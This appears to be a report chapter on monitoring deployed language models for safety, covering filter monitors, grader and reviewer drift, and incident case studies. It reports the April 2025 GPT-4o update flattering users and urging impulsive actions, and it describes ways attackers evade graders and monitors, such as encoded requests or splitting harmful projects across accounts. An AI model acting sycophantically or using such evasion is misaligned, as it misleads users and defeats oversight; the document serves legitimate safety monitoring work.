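*Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, August 2026) describes a monitor for safety filters. The monitor uses small classifiers, trained on a filter's internal state, to estimate whether each of the filter's decisions was wrong. It counts likely errors separately among the requests and responses the filter passed and those it blocked. Sandoval and Topcu tested it in 100 simulated attacks, gradually increasing the share of a new kind of harmful material from zero to 30% of traffic. The monitor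 raised an alarm every time, typically when the share reached 11.5%. It gave a false alarm in 14 of 90 runs on unchanged traffic.

A simpler monitor of the filter's scores also detected all 100 attacks, typically at 13.4%, with no false alarms. Both monitors would probably be too slow for an attack that makes up 1% of traffic. Sandoval and Topcu's monitor also became less sensitive after adapting to earlier attacks, and in two of five series it missed a later attack. In their system, new labeling happens only after an alarm, so nobody would have learned whether the missed attacks did harm.

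Other monitors try to stop a single harmful response while the model is still writing it. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, found that a simple threshold on a safety score worked about as well as more complicated sequential tests, and usually raised the alarm earlier in the response or conversation. The quality of the score mattered more than the choice of method. A monitor using a classifier trained for the task caught nearly all harmful responses, while one using Llama Guard, a general safety filter, caught fewer than 80% of the conversations in which human testers had got a model to misbehave.

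These monitors can prevent harm, whereas an estimate of the monthly rate only records it. But their thresholds are set using labeled examples that must resemble current traffic, so the guarantee can become outdated as traffic changes, just as the original evaluation can. Counting alarms is also a poor way to measure harm, because with a 5% false alarm rate, a monitor on a service that produces ten million responses a month would interrupt about 500,000 harmless ones.

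### What outcome monitoring misses

Some harms are so rare that counting them is not a practical way to detect an increase. If a dangerous failure occurs once in a million responses, detecting a doubling takes about 12 million perfectly graded responses, more than the model in the running example produces in a month. When a failure could kill many people, the developer can't wait for a statistically significant increase. Expert testers can search for the failure directly, using the latest attack methods, and a single confirmed incident report is enough reason to investigate.

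Other harms can't be seen in the conversation. A grader may approve advice about a medicine without knowing that the user has kidney disease. An attacker can also split a harmful project into requests that each look innocent and send them from several accounts, so investigators can look for patterns across linked accounts. Incident reports from users, doctors and companies can reveal what happened after the conversation. They can also help graders learn what to look for, but their number is a poor measure of the harm rate because it depends on publicity and on how easy it is to report.

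Attackers may also learn what the grader misses. If they ask for answers in a code or an obscure language that it handles badly, the measured harm rate could fall while the true rate rises. Schirmer and colleagues warn that a monitor is vulnerable to the same attacks as the model that supplies its score. Human audits of responses that the grader passed can help, but if 10 in 100,000 of those responses are harmful, auditors must read about 30,000 at random for a 95% chance of finding at least one. Expert testers are more efficient because they know what they were trying to obtain, so they can judge whether they got it and then check whether the grader flagged it.

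Some models run where the developer cannot see the traffic. In that case, a business customer can run the monitor itself and report only the current wealth, a single number that reveals almost nothing about what anyone wrote. The developer can average these numbers across customers and still raise an alarm at $100, because an average of fair bets is also fair. This works for a rise that affects most customers, but averaging could hide a problem at one customer, so each customer should also watch its own figure.

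When a developer releases a model's weights, people who run the model have no duty to report anything, so the developer has to rely on incident reports, published attack methods, and outside researchers who test modified versions. The developer can't recall copies already downloaded, so expert testing before the release has to cover what users might do with the weights, including retraining the model to remove its refusals.

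## Finding the cause of a change and choosing what to test again

When a monitor raises an alarm, the developer knows that the reported harm rate has risen, but not why. Users may be asking for different things, the developer may have changed the model or its settings, or the grader may have started labeling the same text differently. A developer that confuses a change in the grader with a change in the model could withdraw a model that works as well as before, or leave a real fault in place.

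### Replaying old and new prompts

To find the cause, the developer changes one element at a time and holds the others fixed. This is possible only if the developer saved the right material at the time of the evaluation: the prompts with the conversations that led up to them, the model's responses, the grader's labels and instructions, and the evaluated model itself with its system prompt, filter and other settings. The procedure has three steps:

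1. Regrade the old responses with the current grader. The text is the same, so if the scores move, the grader or its instructions changed.
2. Run the old prompts on the served model. If the harm rate moves, the model or its settings changed.
3. Run the new prompts on the stored copy of the evaluated model. If the harm rate moves, the inputs changed, and the difference is the staleness error.

Regrading comes first because the other steps rely on the grader. If regrading changes the scores, the developer should pick one version of the grader and use it for all the remaining steps.

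The developer should also compare the labels one response at a time. In the running example, a grader update that adds 10 false flags per 100,000 responses would make harm appear to double. The same update would add about 20 flags in 200,000 stored responses, few enough for people to read. A model grader may label the same text differently on two runs, so the developer should run the old version twice to see how many labels change by chance.

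### An example with two causes

The numbers in this example are invented. The monitor reports 35 harmful responses per 100,000, up from 10 in the evaluation. Unknown to the developer, the share of sensitive requests has grown from 1% to 3%, and an edit to the system prompt has raised the harm rate on those requests from 505 to 1,005 per 100,000. Regrading the old responses gives 10 again, which rules out the grader. Running both sets of prompts on both models gives these harm rates per 100,000:

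| | Old prompts | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluated model | 10 | 20 |
| Served model | 15 | 35 |

The change in prompts alone adds 10 and the change in the model alone adds 5, but together they add 25. The other 10 comes from the combination, because the model now receives three times as many sensitive requests and handles each one worse.

*Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) divides such a total among its causes with Shapley values, a method from game theory. It averages what each cause adds over every order in which the changes could have happened. The system prompt edit adds 5 if it comes before the change in inputs and 15 if it comes after, so its share is 10. The change in inputs adds 10 if it comes first and 20 if it comes second, so its share is 15.

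Those shares don't predict how much a fix would lower the harm rate. Reverting the edit now would lower it by 15, from 35 to 20. A developer that ran only the old prompts would expect a reduction of 5 and might decide not to revert the edit.

Random samples may be too small to show such differences. If the developer replayed a random sample of 200,000 old prompts on each model, it would expect 20 harmful responses from the evaluated model and 30 from the served one, and chance alone would produce a gap that large nearly one time in five. Replaying 10,000 sensitive prompts on each model would give about 50 and 100 harmful responses, too large a gap to be plausibly due to chance.

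### Faults that a replay can miss

In spring 2026, users complained that Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, had become worse. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes. On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning. On March 26, it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for over an hour. On April 16, it added an instruction to keep answers short. Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline.

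Anthropic's evaluations did not reproduce the problems at first. Replaying single prompts would have missed the bug, which appeared only when someone returned to an old session. An unrelated change in how the tool displayed reasoning also hid the bug in most sessions. Anthropic examined the system prompt by removing one line at a time and running a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop in performance. When old prompts give a different result on the served model, developers can use the same method to find which setting is responsible.

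The replay also has to go through the same servers that users reach. InfoQ (2025), a technology news site, reported on three overlapping infrastructure bugs in an earlier episode. One sent requests to the wrong servers, affecting 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour. A clean copy of the model on a test machine would have behaved normally, so a replay there would have missed this bug.

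Anthropic said its evaluations missed this decline partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes (quoted in Willison, 2025). It added that its privacy practices made user reports harder to investigate. Developers can still investigate by asking people who report a problem to share the conversation. Anthropic says users who did this made it possible to find the Claude Code faults.

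Customers can regrade old responses and rerun old prompts themselves. But they can run new prompts on the evaluated model only if the provider still offers that exact version, and the audit of 13 providers found that few customers can confirm that it does.

### Detecting a change in the grader

A developer can check the grader continuously instead of waiting for an alarm. Li tested a way to do this with a fixed reference set of 200 human-labeled items. After every five items of ordinary traffic, the current grader rescores one reference item, and an anytime-valid test tracks the gap between its scores and the human labels. Changes in the product can't affect these items, so the gap can shift only if the grader changes.

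A second test monitors the product's scores. If the reference test raises an alarm first, or within a set number of items after the product test does, the system attributes the change to the grader. Otherwise, it attributes the change to the product.

Li compared his reference test with what he describes as the usual industry practice, a significance test on a rolling window, repeated after every observation. On streams of 1,200 items where nothing changed, the rolling test gave false alarms in 75% of runs with assistant responses and 67% with summaries. The reference test gave false alarms in 3% of runs with either kind of text.

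When Li replaced the grader with a newer version, the reference test detected the change in all 60 runs with assistant responses and 50 of 60 with summaries. With only 50 reference items, and one rescored after every 20 items of traffic, it detected the change in 4 of 60 runs for each kind of text. When the product itself got worse, the system correctly identified the product as the cause in 41 of 60 runs with assistant responses and 56 of 60 with summaries.

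A stricter grading prompt was a harder case because it also lowered the product's scores. With a waiting period of 50 items, the system wrongly identified the product as the cause in 29 of 120 runs with assistant responses. Extending the period to 300 items reduced this to 10 runs. In half of those 120 runs the product had also worsened, but the system identifies only the grader as the cause when both tests raise alarms close together. The developer therefore has to check the product again after correcting the grader.

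If a harm is rare, a random sample of 200 responses would almost certainly include no harmful ones. So a developer would need to pick the reference items deliberately, including many confirmed harmful responses and many harmless ones that graders tend to misread, such as refusals.

The right response also depends on how the grader changed. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three open models score the same research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about 0.3 standard deviations, and the shift was mostly uniform, so a developer could correct the average by adjusting the scale. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones. No single adjustment can fix that, so the developer would have to rescore the old items with the new version.

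Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it wrote a specific justification for each. Its average score was only moderately higher than its predecessor's, so a team watching only the average could have missed that the grader had almost stopped distinguishing good proposals from bad ones. Zhang and Yang recommend against using such a grader at all.

They propose checking a new grader with about 200 calls before relying on it. The check found that GPT-5.5 was a stricter grader than GPT-5.4, and a larger test confirmed this. They chose the check's thresholds after seeing some of their earlier data, and most of their tests used research proposals, so a developer would need to set its own thresholds for grading harm.

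### Strict and lenient reviewers

A change of human reviewers can also hide a change in the product. In the study of the interview agent Zara, one reviewer scored every batch of recordings. A second joined in May and scored about half of each batch from then on. On the same batches, the second reviewer's scores were 0.79 standard deviations lower than the first's.

The agent was improving, but the arrival of the stricter reviewer hid this in the raw average, which rose by only 0.002 standard deviations a month. After adjusting for the reviewers, Zhang and Esposito found a rise of 0.102 a month, or 0.53 over the whole study. Scores from the reviewer who was there throughout rose by a similar 0.124 a month, which supports the adjustment. A firm that relied on the raw average would have concluded that months of engineering work had not improved the agent.

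The second reviewer was stricter than the first about only some problems. The gap between the two was 1.40 standard deviations for delays but only 0.13 for the structure of the conversation, and the second reviewer flagged critical failures 2.2 percentage points less often on the same batches. A single correction for strictness would therefore have made the critical failure rate less accurate, so developers should estimate the difference between reviewers separately for each kind of harm.

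Zhang and Esposito recommend giving part of every batch to two reviewers and having at least one reviewer work on every batch. They also say that each version of a model grader is effectively a new reviewer, so a developer should run the old and new versions side by side for a while. Comparing reviewers can't reveal a drift in standards that they all share. To detect that, the developer can mix old responses into new batches without telling the reviewers which are which.

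### Matching the tests to the cause

If running new prompts on the evaluated model shows that the inputs changed, the developer still has to find out whether people are sending more requests of familiar kinds or requests of a new kind. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) gives a method for separating the two. The method trains a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, and treats inputs that the classifier can't confidently tell apart as shared by both periods. It then divides the drop in performance among three causes: more of the hard cases that were already frequent, a changed relationship between inputs and correct answers, and poor results on cases that used to be rare or absent.

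In one of their examples, a model trained to predict employment in West Virginia was 70% accurate there and 61% accurate in Maryland. If Maryland has more people from groups for which the model was already less accurate, reweighting the West Virginia data may be enough. If Maryland has groups that barely appear in that data, somebody has to collect more data.

A rougher check needs only the harm rate for each kind of request. In the running example, if 3% of requests are sensitive, the predicted overall rate is 20 per 100,000. If the evaluated model's rate on the new prompts is about 20 per 100,000, the change in the mix of requests explains the rise. If the rate is 60, the other 40 come from requests that differ from the old ones in some way the categories don't capture, and people should read the harmful conversations to find out how they differ.

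| What changed | Evidence | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| Grader | Old responses get different labels | Regrade old and new responses with one grader; the model needs no new test |
| Mix of familiar requests | The evaluated model's rate moves about as much as the new mix predicts | Average harm rates, by reweighting old results or sampling current conversations |
| Attack method | Harmful conversations share a new technique, or someone reports a success | The safety filter, with fresh adversarial testing |
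| Uses or tools | New requests fit none of the existing categories | New test categories written for that use |
| Model or settings | Old prompts give a different rate on the served model | The full set of tests |

Reweighting takes the least work of these options because it needs no new model responses, but it assumes that the harm rate for each kind of request is still accurate. It also doesn't help with a new attack, which needs expert testers. They should start from the reported method, try variations on it, and record how many attempts they needed.

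A new use requires a new definition of harm as well as new prompts. OpenAI could not have produced its October 2025 tests for emotional reliance and mental health emergencies by reweighting its old tests. By the time it added them, it had worked with more than 170 mental health experts on how the model should respond.

A changed model needs the full set of evaluations because a small change can affect behaviour that nobody meant to alter. The instruction to keep answers short did this in Claude Code. Anthropic now says it will run a broad set of evaluations on each model every time it changes that tool's system prompt.

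### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The cause was a change in the model rather than in what people asked it. OpenAI had combined several adjustments that each looked beneficial, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes these adjustments together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

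Before release, the update generally did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and decided to release the update. The user trial was unlikely to expose the sycophancy because it relied partly on the same kind of ratings that had helped cause it.

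OpenAI completed the release on Friday, April 25, and watched user feedback and internal signals over the weekend. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and that night OpenAI edited the system prompt to reduce the worst effects. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Running old prompts on the new model would have revealed the fault only if the grader had instructions to look for sycophancy. With the existing instructions, the scores might well have stayed the same. Developers therefore need ways to notice problems that no test covers, such as complaints or expert testers' impressions, and must then write tests for them. OpenAI said afterwards that it was adding checks for sycophancy to its release tests and would block releases because of expert testers' impressions even when the numbers looked good.

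The inputs had also been changing, but more slowly. OpenAI wrote that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it hadn't seen as much even a year earlier. This change probably made sycophancy more dangerous, though it didn't cause it, just as the growth in sensitive requests made the system prompt edit more harmful in the invented example.

### Testing again after a fix

A fix also changes the deployed system, so users and attackers will adapt to it, as the theory of repeated adaptation predicts. Suppose the developer in the invented example reverts the system prompt edit, which lowers the harm rate to 20 per 100,000. The developer then trains the model to answer questions about medicines more cautiously. The harm rate on sensitive requests falls from 505 to 205, and the overall rate on current prompts falls to 11.

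The rate then depends on how people react to the cautious answers. If a third of the sensitive requests disappear because people go back to asking a pharmacist, it falls to 9. If people instead reword half of the sensitive requests in a way that gets the old kind of answer, it rises to 15.5. The developer can't tell which will happen from prompts collected before the fix.

The developer therefore needs two kinds of follow-up. Running the stored prompts immediately shows whether the fix works on the requests that led to it. Fresh samples taken later show how people have responded. If users close 30% of the remaining gap each week, about half of the adaptation will have happened after two weeks and almost 90% after six, so those are sensible times to sample. After a change to a safety filter, adversarial testing has to continue for longer, because an attacker may take months to find a new method.

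User complaints can also lead a developer to make a change that risks bringing back an old problem. In August 2025, after people complained that GPT-5 felt too cold, OpenAI made it warmer, with phrases such as "good question". Since more warmth could have brought back the flattery of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI tested for flattery again and found no increase, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates GPT-5 tone to sound warmer after user feedback*. Because these tests were internal, they could not show how people would talk to the new model after some weeks of use.

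If a developer releases several fixes at once, it will have trouble telling which caused any later change. It can avoid this by releasing the fixes one at a time, each to a random subset of users first. In an emergency, the developer may have to change everything immediately, but it can still save a copy of the system after each step and later run the same prompts on every copy.
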